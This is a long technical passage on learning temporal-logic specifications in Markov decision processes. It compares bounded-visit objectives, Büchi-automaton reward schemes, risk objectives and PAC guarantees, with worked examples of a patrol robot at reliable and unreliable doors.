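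Whether a satisfaction probability of zero is a defect depends on why the designer wanted a bound. Brihaye and colleagues give the example of a server that must grant its clients' requests. The operator doesn't want requests to wait arbitrarily long, so a strict limit expresses what she needs better than "eventually" does. If she needs a guaranteed limit on the number of attempts and each attempt may fail, zero is the correct answer because no controller can guarantee this. If a designer chose K only to make learning easier, the same result gives her no useful information about her task.

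Another possibility is to demand different things surely and almost surely. Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, studies policies that guarantee one average payoff per window on every path and a higher one with probability one. He also studies a weaker demand, under which the policy reaches the higher payoff with probability at least 1 − ε, for any chosen ε > 0. With a given window length, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether such policies exist, as it can for each demand separately, but the combined policies may need more memory. For the weaker demand, his upper limit on the memory is of the order

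m · log(1/ε) / p^m + ℓ

where m is the number of states, p the smallest transition probability and ℓ the window length.

The first term also shows how slowly P_K may approach its limit. In the worst case, the robot reaches a sure state within m steps with probability p^m, so it may need about m · ln(1/ε) / p^m steps before its probability of having reached one is within ε of the maximum. For 10 states, p = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, this is about 47,000 steps. The lock that stays open needs only K = 7 for the same ε, so the worst case is a poor starting point for choosing K. Gaba and Brihaye et al. also both assume that the transition probabilities are known, but a learning agent has to discover them.

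### Why the grid experiment has a winning region

The robot in the experiment by Oura and Ushio also moves at random, which could cause the same problem that the patrol robot has at the unreliable door. Oura and Ushio's robot has four actions, each named after two directions. Under "up-left", for example, it moves up or left with probability 0.5 each. If a wall blocks one of the two directions, it moves in the other with probability one.

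Suppose the robot has to reach the upper left corner. Every "up-left" move brings it one cell closer, whether it goes up or left. From the opposite corner of the 5 × 5 grid, it therefore arrives after exactly eight moves, whichever route it takes by chance.

This also depends on where the target is. If the target is a single cell, away from the walls, and the robot is directly to its right, "up-left" may move the robot up and "down-left" may move it down, so no action is certain to reach the target and the robot could miss it forever. The experiment found a winning region, so the layout must allow the robot to be certain to reach both areas from that region.

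A small change would empty this region. Suppose the blue and green areas are in opposite corners, there is no red area, and each move has a 1% chance of failing and leaving the robot where it is. If every move fails, the robot never arrives, so no state is sure any more, and the satisfaction probability is 0 for every K.

The practical effect would be tiny. A round trip between the corners takes 16 successful moves, and K = 20 allows 21 transitions between two visits to the same corner. The robot therefore exceeds the bound only if at least 6 of 21 moves fail, which has a probability of about 5 in 100 million. Over 1,000 round trips, the probability of a violation at either corner is at most about 0.01%. This matters outside simulation because real robots do slip occasionally, and an accurate model would then have no winning region, even though a model that leaves out the slips would have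 one and give nearly correct predictions.

### A procedure for choosing K

The designer should first decide the longest gap between visits she would accept, since the robot may use all of it to reduce risk. With the patrol robot's dwell times, a visit every 15 minutes on average means K = 20, which is the largest K worth considering.

Next, she can calculate the longest unavoidable gap. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. For GF r, the calculation works as follows:

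1. Give every state labelled r the level 0.
2. Give a state the level n + 1 if it has no level yet and some action leads only to states with levels up to n. Repeat this until nothing changes.
3. If every action in an r state may lead to a state without a level, the robot can't be certain of coming back. Remove that state from the goals and start again.

The starting value for K is the highest level that the robot can't avoid, either at the start or just after a visit. With the reliable door, the corridor has level 1, so K = 1. With the detour, it has level 30. With the unreliable door, trying the door may lead back to the corridor, so the corridor never gets a level and the designer knows at once that no K will work. For the two opposite corners without slips, K = 15 by the same reasoning, because the robot spends 15 steps away from a corner before returning.

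An agent that discovers transitions by exploring may miss a rare one, and the starting value of K may then be too low. The designer should therefore raise K in steps and watch the satisfaction probability. She shouldn't read this probability from values learned with γ = 0.9999, for the reason given above. It is safer to check whether the start is in the winning region and, if it isn't, to use the estimated transition probabilities to calculate the probability of reaching the region, without discounting.

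If the probability reaches the best value for the original specification, she can stop raising K. A K slightly above that point gives the robot some room to reduce risk, but makes visits rarer and the automaton larger. If the probability is still climbing slowly, as with the lock that stays open, she can stop when the remaining gain no longer matters to her. If it stays flat below the best value for the original specification even when K equals the number of states (for GF r), chance is the obstacle, and she has two options.

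One is to fix a mission length. For n rounds and an acceptable violation probability δ, a robot that always tries a door with success probability p needs approximately

K ≥ ln(n/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p))

With 1,000 rounds, δ = 1% and p = 1/2, K = 17 is enough. With p = 0.1, it takes K = 110. The mission length has little effect on K, since doubling the number of rounds at the unreliable door adds only one step.

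A fixed mission length makes the satisfaction probability informative again, but it doesn't restore the risk part of the method. Each extra step of waiting at the unreliable door doubles the probability of a violation in that round. Oura and Ushio's ranking puts the satisfaction probability first, so the robot would never wait, however large K is, and its average risk would stay at 4 per step.

The designer can do better by setting a separate limit on waiting. Suppose K = 40, and the robot waits for 20 steps in each round before it starts trying. It still has 20 attempts, so the probability of a violation within 1,000 rounds is 0.1%, as in the table above for K = 20. Its average risk falls from 4 to (20 + 2 + 10)/23, or about 1.39. This policy is not optimal under the ranking, because a robot that tried at once would have 40 attempts, but a ceiling on the violation probability allows this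 kind of compromise.

The other option is to drop the bound and learn GF r directly. The robot that always tries the unreliable door then correctly gets a satisfaction probability of 1.

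## Learning the specification without a bound

Without a bound, reaching a state in the product never proves a violation, so there is no unsafe state to penalise when the agent waits too long. Methods for the original objective reward visits to accepting states instead.

### An automaton that works while the agent acts

For GF r, the two-state Büchi automaton described earlier is enough. It is deterministic, so the agent only has to update q after each step. But no deterministic Büchi automaton exists for FG a, because a Büchi automaton for this formula has to guess the step from which a will always hold.

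Guessing can lower an agent's chance of success when the right guess depends on future chance events. Suppose an automaton accepts every sequence of fair coin tosses but has to branch before the first toss. One branch accepts only sequences that start with heads, and the other only those that start with tails. The true satisfaction probability is 1, but an agent that has to pick a branch before the toss succeeds only half the time. This automaton is therefore not good for MDPs.

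*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have two parts and restrict guessing to jumps from the first part to the second. In the first part, the automaton follows the labels, but it may also jump without reading one. The second part contains all the accepting states and has no choices and no way back. In the product, a jump is an extra action that changes q but not s.

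For FG a, the second part has an accepting state, where the automaton stays as long as a holds, and a trap state, which it enters if a fails. If the agent jumps too early, it ends up in the trap and can't correct the mistake until the next episode. But it loses nothing by waiting until it reaches a place where it can keep a true forever. With a suitable construction, such an automaton is good for MDPs. Programs such as Owl, Spot and Rabinizer translate LTL formulas into automata of this kind.

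### Reaching an accepting end component

With probability one, a path in the product eventually stays in an end component. An end component that contains an accepting state is called an accepting end component. A policy can stay in it forever by choosing at random among the actions that cannot leave it. The path then visits every state of the component, including the accepting one, infinitely often with probability one. A path that eventually visits only non-accepting states violates the specification.

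The maximum probability of satisfying the specification is therefore the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. This reduces a problem about visiting states infinitely often to one about reaching a set of states once.

For the unreliable door, the product has only two states, the corridor and the accepting checkpoint. Trying the door leads to either state, and returning leads to the corridor. The robot can therefore get from each state to the other, which makes the whole product an accepting end component. Since the robot starts inside it, the highest probability of satisfying the specification is 1, compared with 0 under every bound K. A winning region has to be safe on every path, but an end component allows any number of failed attempts as long as each attempt had a positive chance of success.

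Like the winning region, accepting end components depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that the exact probabilities matter only for reaching these components. If the model is known, a graph algorithm can find them. A model-free agent has no graph, so it has to rely on the reward to find them.

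### A coin toss at every accepting state

Falah and colleagues use a reward scheme that Hahn and colleagues introduced in 2019 for ordinary MDPs. The designer chooses a number ζ slightly below 1. Whenever the process leaves an accepting state, it jumps with probability 1 − ζ to a new sink state, where it stays forever, and otherwise continues as usual. The agent receives a reward of 1 per unit of time in the sink and nothing elsewhere.

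In continuous time, the construction multiplies the rates of the ordinary transitions by ζ and adds a transition to the sink with rate (1 − ζ)λ, where λ is the original total rate. The total rate remains λ, so the dwell times don't change.

The long-run average reward of a path is 1 if it reaches the sink and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected average reward is its probability of reaching the sink. In an accepting end component, a suitable policy visits accepting states infinitely often. It avoids the sink for n visits with probability ζⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, so it reaches the sink with probability one. An agent that stays in a component without accepting states never reaches the sink. The only error comes from accepting states that the agent passes on the way to a component and never revisits. These can send the agent to the sink even when its path would not have satisfied the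 specification, but the chance of this shrinks as ζ approaches 1.

Falah and colleagues prove that, for every ζ above some threshold ζ′ < 1, a policy that maximises the average reward also maximises the satisfaction probability.

Standard algorithms for learning average rewards need strong assumptions about the process, so a second step replaces the average with a discounted sum. Every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is a positional policy that maximises the discounted reward for every discount factor above some threshold. Such a policy also maximises the average reward. Falah and colleagues extend this result to continuous time by adding self-loops until every state has the same total rate, which makes the process equivalent to an ordinary MDP. With a discount factor close enough to one, Q-learning therefore converges to a policy with the highest satisfaction probability.

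The agent doesn't need to build the sink, because it can toss a biased coin at each transition from an accepting state. With probability 1 − ζ, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

The printed pseudocode ends the episode at the first reward, but its last update mistakenly adds the discounted value of the next state. The learned values would therefore include rewards after the first, and the agent would favor frequent accepting visits over guaranteed ones. Suppose one option always leads to a component with an accepting visit every tenth step, while another leads with probability 1/2 to a component with an accepting visit at every step and otherwise fails. The first option satisfies the specification with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5, but the printed update would value them in the ratio 0.1 to 0.5. An implementation should omit the next state's value when the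 reward is 1.

### The unreliable door with a coin toss

A robot that always tries the unreliable door reaches the sink with probability one, and a robot that waits forever never does. With a discount factor γ per step, the value of always trying is approximately

1 / (1 + 3(1 − γ)/(1 − ζ))

The 3 is again the average number of steps in a round.

| | ζ = 0.99 | ζ = 0.999 | ζ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
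| γ = 0.9999 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| γ = 0.99999 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The true satisfaction probability is 1 in every case. The agent still learns the right policy, because waiting only delays the reward and lowers the value. But the value estimates the probability well only if 1 − γ is much smaller than 1 − ζ. A designer who raises ζ to be safe therefore has to raise γ even further.

A higher ζ also makes rewards rarer. In an episode of 300 steps, this robot reaches the checkpoint about 100 times. With ζ = 0.99, about 63% of such episodes produce a reward, but with ζ = 0.9999 only about 1% do.

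### When ζ is too low

Falah and colleagues are right that their method needs no bound on visits, but ζ and γ also have to exceed thresholds that the designer doesn't know. Suppose action A leads to an accepting end component with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails without passing any accepting state. Action B passes 300 accepting states once each and then always fails. The satisfaction probabilities are 0.9 and 0. The probability of reaching the sink is 0.9 for A and 1 − ζ³⁰⁰ for B:

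| ζ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.95 | B |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.26 | A |
| 0.9999 | 0.9 | 0.03 | A |

With ζ = 0.99, the agent chooses an action that is certain to fail and gives it a score of 0.95. The safe threshold for ζ in this example is about 0.9924. If B passed 3,000 accepting states, the threshold would be about 0.9992.

The same thing can happen in a very small model. Suppose an accepting state returns to itself with probability 0.999 and moves to a trap with probability 0.001, so the agent stays for 1,000 steps on average before it fails. With ζ = 0.99, this state scores 0.91 and would still beat action A. The threshold therefore depends on transition probabilities as well as model size. For GF r, by contrast, the smallest K that allows sure satisfaction depends only on which transitions are possible.

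Setting K too small makes the satisfaction probability of the bounded objective too low, which is a conservative error, but setting ζ too low makes the score before discounting too high, and the policy may never satisfy the specification. But ζ doesn't change the objective, so any value above the threshold gives a policy that is optimal for the original specification, whereas no value of K does this for the unreliable door.

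A better-designed reward cannot fully solve the problem. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Alur and colleagues that no way of translating the goal of reaching a target into discounted rewards always preserves optimal, or even nearly optimal, policies. For any fixed discount factor, a target can be so many steps away that the agent would prefer a closer one that it is less likely to reach.

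### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues replace the coin toss with a second discount factor. The agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B in every accepting state and applies the discount factor γ_B there. In all other states the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ. If every state on a path is accepting, the total is

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1

The total for any path lies between 0 and 1. A policy's value converges to its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, provided that γ_B also approaches 1 but more slowly, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to zero. For example, γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ) meets this condition and gives γ_B = 0.99 when γ = 0.9999.

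Here γ_B has the same role as ζ. If γ is practically 1, a path that visits b accepting states and then fails has a total reward of 1 − γ_B^b, the same formula as for action B. With the values Bozkurt and colleagues used in their experiments, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, B would again beat A. They prove that a safe threshold for γ exists, but like the one for Oura and colleagues' penalties, it depends on probabilities that the agent doesn't know. The advantage over the coin toss is that the agent gets a small reward at every accepting visit instead of a large one at about every hundredth.

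Discounting is also necessary for Q-learning to converge to the right values. Suppose γ is 1 everywhere outside the accepting states and every Q-table entry starts at 1. Waiting in the corridor brings no reward and leads back to the corridor, where the best entry is still 1. The update therefore leaves the entry for waiting at 1, so waiting forever looks like a perfect policy.

One of the two experiments simulates a robot in a nursery. The robot must repeatedly check on a baby, return to its charger, avoid a dangerous area and notify an adult if the baby wakes up. The automaton has 47 states and the product has 940. When the robot moves, it goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and sideways with probability 0.2, so chance can delay it again and again, like the patrol robot at the unreliable door. After 100,000 episodes, it had learned a policy that reaches the baby almost surely.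 In the other experiment, the agent had to reach a safe place in a grid. It also estimated probabilities between 0 and 1, such as 0.8 for a cell next to an unsafe one.

### Average rewards without restarts

The methods so far restart the agent at the end of each episode. A robot that learns without restarts may get stuck in one branch of the automaton. For example, the specification FG a ∨ FG ¬a requires a to become either permanently true or permanently false. Once the automaton has jumped to the branch for a, it can't go back, so the agent never learns about the other branch.

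Kazemi and colleagues (journal version 2026) solve this by adding an action that resets the automaton to its initial state. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and a negative reward c for each reset, and it maximises the long-run average reward without discounting.

The reset is harmless only if the specification can still be satisfied after any finite beginning. Kazemi and colleagues therefore require absolute liveness, which means that a sequence satisfying the specification still satisfies it when any finite sequence is added in front. GF r and FG a have this property. The Mars rover's specification doesn't, because a visit to the crevasse at the start would violate it permanently. The decision process must also be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under these two conditions the best satisfaction probability is always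 0 or 1, which excludes cases like the choice between A and B.

The penalty c is again a hidden parameter. If a policy can collect 49 rewards between resets, a penalty of 49 only just cancels them. Kazemi and colleagues prove that every c below some threshold works, but the threshold depends on how rarely a policy can reset, which in turn depends on the unknown process. They chose c by hand in their ten main examples. A value of −1 was enough in eight of them, but one needed −2 and another needed −150.

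They compared their method with the Hahn and Bozkurt schemes by sampling 200 parameter combinations for each method on each example and training each combination for 10 million steps without restarts. In many examples, none of the sampled combinations worked for the earlier schemes, while some always worked for the new method. With restarts, the earlier schemes could also learn optimal policies, and neither approach was consistently faster. On one small grid, the new method took 1 second, compared with 20 for the Hahn scheme and 10 for the Bozkurt scheme. On the "doublegrid" example, it took 16 seconds, compared with about 3 for each of the others.

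### What the 2023 experiments show

Falah and colleagues tested both of their semantics on ten models, with ζ = 0.99 and 20,000 episodes of 300 steps. The results are averages over three runs. This table gives four of the ten models under the satisfaction semantics:

| Model | Product states | Satisfaction probability | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 8 | 1 | 1.7 seconds |
| Job scheduling | 7,405 | 1 | 4.3 seconds |
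| Largest queueing system | 24,672 | 1 | 15.2 seconds |
| Workstation cluster | 122 | 0.999779 | 94.3 seconds |

In all ten models, the learned estimate matches the exact value in every printed digit. Learning took between 1.7 and 94.3 seconds. One of the smaller models took the longest, and Falah and colleagues don't explain why.

These results show that the method can handle products with tens of thousands of states, but they hardly test the choice of ζ. In nine of the ten models the best satisfaction probability is 1, so before discounting, any ζ below 1 ranks the best policy first. A policy that violates the specification with positive probability has a positive probability of never reaching the sink, so it scores below 1. An error like the one with action B can occur only if the best satisfaction probability is below 1. In the tenth model it is 0.999779, which leaves little room for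 such an error.

In the Mars model, the two semantics lead to different policies. From the safe starting zone, action b leads to a green zone with probability 0.9 and to the crevasse with probability 0.1. Under the satisfaction semantics, the agent avoids b and alternates between actions a and c, which move it between the safe zone and a green one, so it satisfies the specification with probability 1. Under the expectation semantics, the agent chooses b, and the reported value is 0.9.

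If both steps of the safe route take equally long on average, the rover spends half its time in a green zone. If drones that survive action b stay in a green zone, a fleet spends 90% of its time there on average. Under the expectation semantics, the reward is the dwell time in accepting states, so it needs no ζ, but the discount factor must still be close enough to one.

The satisfaction result of 1 also suggests that the program handles the end of an episode correctly. The update in the printed pseudocode would probably have favoured b, because b leads to more frequent visits.

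### How much data is enough

All these methods converge as the number of observations goes to infinity, but a designer wants to know when she can stop collecting data. With a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, she can calculate in advance how many observations are enough to learn a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ.

For LTL, this is impossible in general if the transition probabilities are completely unknown. Palasamudram and colleagues attribute the result to Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) and Alur and colleagues (2022), and note that it holds even when the task is only to reach a target.

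For example, suppose a robot must choose once between two corridors, each with a jammed door at the end. One door opens with probability p at each attempt, and the other never opens. The robot can try each door n times during training. If p = 1/(100n), all attempts at both doors fail with a probability of about 99%, and the robot can then only guess. A wrong guess lowers the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. For any n the designer chooses, a small enough p makes n attempts too few.

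PAC guarantees become possible with additional knowledge. Palasamudram and colleagues list three kinds that earlier methods assume:

- a lower limit on the positive transition probabilities;
- the mixing time, which is roughly how long the process takes to forget where it started;
- the expected distance to the target.

In the corridor example, suppose the designer knows that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.01. If a door can open, the chance that it stays shut for 459 attempts in a row is below 1%. After 459 failures, the robot can therefore conclude with 99% confidence that the door cannot open.

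Palasamudram and colleagues do without this knowledge by guessing. In stage n, their algorithm assumes that the smallest positive probability is at least 1/2ⁿ and sets both the permitted error and the permitted failure probability to 1/2ⁿ. The assumption is true from some stage on. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail. Once the assumption is true and the permitted error is below the smallest gap in value between an optimal positional policy and a suboptimal one, every successful stage returns an exactly optimal policy.

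However, the agent doesn't detect when it has reached this stage. The paper gives a lower limit on the gap, but for a grid of 25 cells with four actions and moves that succeed with probability 1/2, this limit is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁶. The permitted error would fall below that only after some 450 stages. In practice the algorithm was much faster, and on nine benchmarks the learned policy reached its final quality at a median of stage 2. On one of them, the agent had a good policy long before it could confirm this, because the calculated limits on the satisfaction probability began to converge only around stage 16.

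Other results give weaker guarantees. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, Le and colleagues (2024) proved convergence for LTL by solving a sequence of discounted problems with discount factors approaching one, but did not provide an implementation. Majumdar and colleagues (2025) proved a guarantee on regret, the performance lost during learning compared with an optimal policy. This guarantee still allows the agent to use suboptimal policies infinitely often.

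### Whether K makes a guarantee easier

The bounded objective is no easier to learn with a guarantee, even though a violation shows up after finitely many steps, because the corridor example also works for safety. Suppose the robot has to choose between two patrol routes. On one, it exceeds the bound K with probability p in each round, and on the other it never does. The satisfaction probabilities are 0 and 1. If p is small enough, the robot sees no violation on either route during training and again has to guess which route is safe.

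The probability of staying safe is one minus the probability of reaching the unsafe state, so maximising one minimises the other. Both depend on an infinite future. A guarantee for the bounded objective therefore needs the same kind of extra knowledge as one for the unbounded objective.

A fixed mission length does help. If an unobserved violation has a probability of at most 0.00001 at each step, it has at most a 1% chance of occurring within 1,000 steps. For a single action that the robot repeats throughout the mission, about 460,000 trials without a violation are enough to establish that per-step limit with 99% confidence, and the designer can calculate the number of trials without knowing any transition probability. But a mission length alone doesn't help with GF r, because any 1,000 steps are compatible with both satisfying and violating it. The designer also needs K, which defines what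 counts as a violation during the mission.

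## Adding a risk objective when there is no bound

Oura and Ushio first find the winning region and then minimise risk inside it. This works because every combination of the remaining actions satisfies the bounded objective. Without the bound K, the same two steps can produce a policy that violates the specification.

### Waiting once does no harm, waiting forever does

Without a counter, the product for the reliable door has only two states, the corridor C and the checkpoint R, and no single wait makes GF r impossible. An agent that removes only the actions that would make the specification impossible therefore removes none.

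In the second step, the agent minimises the long-term risk over all actions. With γ_r = 0.9, waiting forever has a long-term risk of 10. Going to the checkpoint once and waiting forever afterwards has a risk of 1 + 0.9 × (10 + 0.9 × 10) = 18.1. The agent therefore waits in C, and it does so every time because its policy is positional.

Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018) explain in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* that an agent under a safety constraint can restrict itself to safe actions and then run an ordinary learning algorithm. This approach fails for parity objectives, which can express every omega-regular objective on a suitable product. They add that reducing a parity objective to a safety objective can leave the agent arbitrarily far from the best value.

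In the patrol robot example, the lowest average risk per step with a bound K exceeds 1 by 9/(K + 1). If a step at the checkpoint had a risk of c instead of 10, the excess would be (c − 1)/(K + 1). For K = 20, the excess is 0.43 when c = 10 and 47.6 when c = 1,000.

### Discounted risk has no best policy

Every step has a risk of at least 1, which adds up to 10 after discounting. Each step at the checkpoint adds another 9, discounted to the time of the visit. If the robot is at the checkpoint at steps t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, its long-term risk is

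V = 10 + 9 · E[ 0.9^t₁ + 0.9^t₂ + 0.9^t₃ + … ]

A policy that satisfies GF r has to visit the checkpoint, so its long-term risk V is above 10. If the robot waits one extra step before following this policy, it still satisfies GF r, but its risk drops to 1 + 0.9V, which is 10% closer to 10. This works for every policy that satisfies GF r, including those that use more memory or random choices, so none of them has the lowest risk. Waiting longer brings the risk as close to 10 as we like, but only a robot that never visits the checkpoint reaches 10.

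Settling for a nearly optimal policy gives a designer little assurance under discounting. Suppose the robot waits for 80 steps (about 40 minutes) and then goes to the checkpoint at every opportunity forever. Its long-term risk is below 10.01, even though its average risk after the wait is the highest of any patrol. After the 80 steps, waiting another 80 is again better by the same calculation, so a robot that regularly replanned this way would never leave the corridor.

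### Average risk has a best policy, but it needs unlimited memory

The long-run average gives no advantage to postponing a fixed set of visits, because any finite beginning has no effect on it. The lowest possible average risk for the patrol robot is 1, and a robot can satisfy GF r and still achieve it. It spends one step in the corridor before the first visit, two before the second, three before the third and so on. After n rounds, its average risk is

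1 + 18/(n + 3)

This is 1.17 after 100 rounds and 1.02 after 1,000. With the dwell times used earlier, the robot makes about 1,440 visits in the first year and about 600 in the second. By the end of the first year, it waits about 12 hours between visits. The policy is optimal, but few operators would want it.

The robot also has to remember the current round number, which grows without limit. Kazemi and colleagues explain why finite memory isn't enough. A finite-memory policy that visits the checkpoint infinitely often with probability one spends a fixed positive share f of its time there in the long run. The patrol robot's average risk is therefore 1 + 9f, which is above 1. In their own example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each of k steps, then gives up two steps' reward to visit the required state, so it averages k/(k + 2). With k = 98, its average is 2% below the maximum.

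Randomness can replace memory if the designer accepts almost sure satisfaction:

| Policy with the reliable door | Memory | Satisfies GF r | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 corridor steps before each visit | counts to 20 | surely | 1.43 |
| goes with probability 0.05 at each corridor step | none | almost surely | 1.43 |
| n corridor steps before visit n | unlimited | surely | 1 |
| always waits | none | no | 1 |

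The robot in the second row needs no memory, but there is no limit on how long it may stay away. About 5% of its rounds have more than 60 corridor steps.

K removes the need to choose between these policies. With the counter, the product is finite and every combination of surviving actions is safe, so some positional policy on the product has the lowest discounted risk. But K only determines when the robot has to stop postponing, and doesn't identify a best policy for GF r.

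For the reliable door, a designer who uses average risk could specify a tolerance ε instead of a bound. With ε = 0.1, the policy's average risk must be within 0.1 of the lowest average, which requires 9/(K + 1) ≤ 0.1. The smallest K that satisfies this is 89, which gives the same patrol as the bound.

With the unreliable door, the robot can wait for 87 steps and then try the door until it opens. This policy has an average risk of 1.1 and satisfies GF r almost surely. Under the bounded objective, the best satisfaction probability is 0 for every K. A method that accepts a tolerance instead of a bound can therefore find a useful policy where bounded synthesis finds none.

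### Alternating between low risk and exploration

Křetínský and colleagues give such a method for average rewards. Their agent knows which transitions are possible and a lower limit on their probabilities, but not the exact probabilities or the rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the patrol robot's reward could be (10 − risk)/9, which is 1 in the corridor and 0 at the checkpoint.

Suppose the whole process is one end component and the smallest number in the parity objective is even, so that visiting every state infinitely often satisfies the objective. The agent then proceeds as follows:

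1. It chooses actions at random for L steps and estimates the transition probabilities and rewards.
2. It computes a policy with the best average reward in the estimated model, ignoring the specification.
3. It follows this policy for O steps, then chooses actions at random for as many steps as there are states, and repeats this step forever.

The random blocks take care of the specification. Each has a positive probability of reaching the required state, and this probability has a fixed lower limit, so with probability one infinitely many blocks reach it. If O is large, the random blocks hardly affect the average. For any chosen ε and γ, the agent satisfies the objective with probability one, and its average reward is within ε of the best value with probability at least 1 − γ. (Here γ is a failure probability, not a discount factor.)

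The patrol robot has two states, so each random block lasts two steps. With the reliable door, the robot reaches the checkpoint during a block with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The average risk is therefore 1 + 6.75/(O + 2), which is below 1.1 when O = 66. With the unreliable door, a block succeeds with probability 7/16, and the robot still satisfies GF r almost surely.

This policy needs only finite memory, but its estimates may be far off, however long the first step is. An agent with unlimited memory can avoid this by continuing to learn, with longer and longer phases of exploration and optimisation. In the same kind of end component, it achieves exactly the best average reward with probability one.

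Sure satisfaction requires a different approach, because random blocks could all fail. After a certain number of blocks, the agent checks whether it has reached the required state. If it hasn't, it switches permanently to a policy that is certain to satisfy the specification. It allows more blocks before each successive check, so the total probability of ever switching stays below γ.

The door with the 30-step detour shows why the allowance has to grow. Suppose the robot may try the unreliable door ten times in the first round, eleven times in the second and so on, and switches to the detour forever if it uses up its attempts in any round. The probability that it ever switches is at most 1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + …, or about 0.2%, and every path satisfies GF r. If the robot had ten attempts in every round, it would almost surely switch eventually. This approach fails when the unreliable door is the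 only route, because no policy then satisfies GF r on every path.

Křetínský and colleagues also prove that their guarantees are the best possible in general. In one of their examples, two good regions lie on either side of a state that the agent may visit only finitely often. The agent must cross this state to compare the regions, so it eventually has to commit to one based on finite data. If the specification must hold surely or almost surely, even an agent with unlimited memory cannot guarantee a nearly optimal average with probability one.

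The results are theoretical, and the numbers behind them are large. The general bound on the amount of exploration grows exponentially with the number of states. The required accuracy is also demanding. To ensure that a policy computed from estimates is within ε of the best one, Křetínský and colleagues use estimates of the transition probabilities with an error of at most

ε · π_min / (24 · |Q|)

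where π_min is the smallest positive probability and |Q| the number of states. For the blue and green patrol with 100 product states, π_min = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, this is about 0.00002. A standard calculation (Hoeffding's inequality) gives about six billion observations to estimate one probability this accurately with 99% confidence. The guarantee only says that this many are sufficient, and far fewer might do in practice.

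### Calling the agent back at random

Kazemi and colleagues avoid estimating the model. Their agent first maximises the satisfaction probability and then an average reward, the same kind of ranking that Oura and Ushio use. They add a single bit to the product:

- While the bit is 0, the agent receives the ordinary reward. At each step, the bit changes to 1 with probability β.
- While the bit is 1, the agent receives the ordinary reward plus a negative constant c₁. The constant is low enough that every reward in this mode is worse than every ordinary reward.
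- When the agent makes an accepting transition, the bit returns to 0.

The agent can also reset the automaton or the bit at any time, for a large penalty c₂. These resets let the agent reach every state of the product from any other. The result is an ordinary average-reward problem. The agent can solve it with Differential Q-learning, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward instead of discounting.

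For the patrol robot, the ordinary reward is minus the risk, so c₁ has to be below −9. With the reliable door and β = 0.01, the robot waits in the corridor until the bit changes, which takes 100 steps on average, and then goes to the checkpoint. Its average risk is about 1.09. A smaller β brings the average closer to 1 and makes visits rarer, so β controls much the same trade-off as K, but it sets no upper limit on the gap between visits.

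Kazemi and colleagues show that for every ε > 0, a finite-memory policy of this kind comes within ε of the best average reward while maximising the satisfaction probability. They then turn the learned policy into an exactly optimal policy with unlimited memory.

The guarantee holds for unknown processes only if the penalties are large enough. Suppose the door opens in only one of 100 attempts, with β = 0.01, c₁ = −10 and c₂ = −100. If the robot goes to the door whenever the bit changes, it needs 100 attempts on average, at a reward of −11 each. Including the waiting time, its average reward is about −6 per step. If it resets the bit instead and keeps waiting, it averages about −2 per step. The robot would therefore learn never to visit the checkpoint, so a safe value of c₂ depends on the probability that the door opens, which the designer doesn't know.

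As in their method without costs, the process must be communicating and the specification must have absolute liveness. Oura and Ushio's specification lacks absolute liveness because it forbids the robot from entering the red area. A designer could first remove all actions that may lead there, since the two-step approach works for this safety requirement, and then learn the rest of the specification with the extra bit, provided the robot can still get from every remaining state to every other.

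### Limits on probabilities instead of costs

Some constraints concern the probability of an event instead of a cost. Wagner and colleagues maximise the probability that an agent visits one set of states infinitely often, while requiring it to visit a second set infinitely often with probability at least q. For example, a robot might service several locations as reliably as possible, provided that it keeps returning to its charger forever with probability at least 0.95.

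They simplify this problem by merging each maximal end component into a single state. In a merged state, the agent either leaves or stays forever, and staying satisfies the objective, the constraint, both or neither. The problem is now about reaching one of these outcomes rather than visiting states repeatedly.

An optimal policy may still require a random choice, but the agent needs to make it only once, at the start. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, the agent can stay in a safe state or leave it. If it leaves, it is equally likely to reach the target or a forbidden state, and the probability of avoiding the forbidden state must be at least 0.9. The best policy therefore leaves with a total probability of 0.2. The agent can achieve this by choosing at the start to always stay, with probability 0.8, or to leave, with probability 0.2. A memoryless agent that chooses at random at every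 step can't, because even a 1% chance of leaving per step means that it almost surely leaves eventually. Wagner and colleagues prove that a mixture of two policies is always enough, although each may have to choose actions at random. With one extra bit of memory to alternate between the two sets, both policies can be deterministic.

The number of observations needed for each state and action is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

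1/p + B/ε²

Here p is a lower limit on the positive transition probabilities inside end components, and B is an upper limit on the expected time before a deterministic stationary policy settles into its long-run behaviour. For p = 0.01, B = 20 and ε = 0.05, the terms are 100 and 8,000. Wagner and colleagues prove an almost matching lower limit, so no algorithm can do much better in general. The agent needs a simulator that lets it try any action in any state. If p and B are unknown, a version that gradually changes their assumed values still converges, but the designer can't calculate when to stop.

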